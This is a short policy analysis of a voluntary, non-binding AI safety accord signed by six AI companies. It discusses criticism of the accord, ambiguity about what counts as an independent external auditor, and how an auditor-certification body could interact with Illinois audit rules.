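Meta and Nvidia signed the accord even though their chief executives had reportedly opposed the draft executive order. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", was much easier to accept than the order. It is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties.

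AI Central complained that the accord falls short of what each of the six companies had publicly demanded. That is true of Anthropic and OpenAI but not of Meta and Nvidia, which hadn't demanded new rules. The accord also says that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". AI Central's better point is that if Congress did so without adding anything, it would be enacting a standard that the biggest companies already claim to meet.

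The authority could make the accord more demanding. The accord doesn't specify whether an "independent external auditor" must be a team of experts with access to a company's training records, or could be a consultant who reads its published policies and signs a letter. A certification scheme would have to define this. The authority could also withdraw its certificate from an auditor who approved everything.

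Federal law doesn't require such audits yet. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, several bipartisan bills in Congress would, but none had passed by late November. Illinois, however, will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. If the state accepted the authority's certificates as proof that an auditor was qualified, a private body founded by three AI companies would help decide who may audit those companies, without any federal action.
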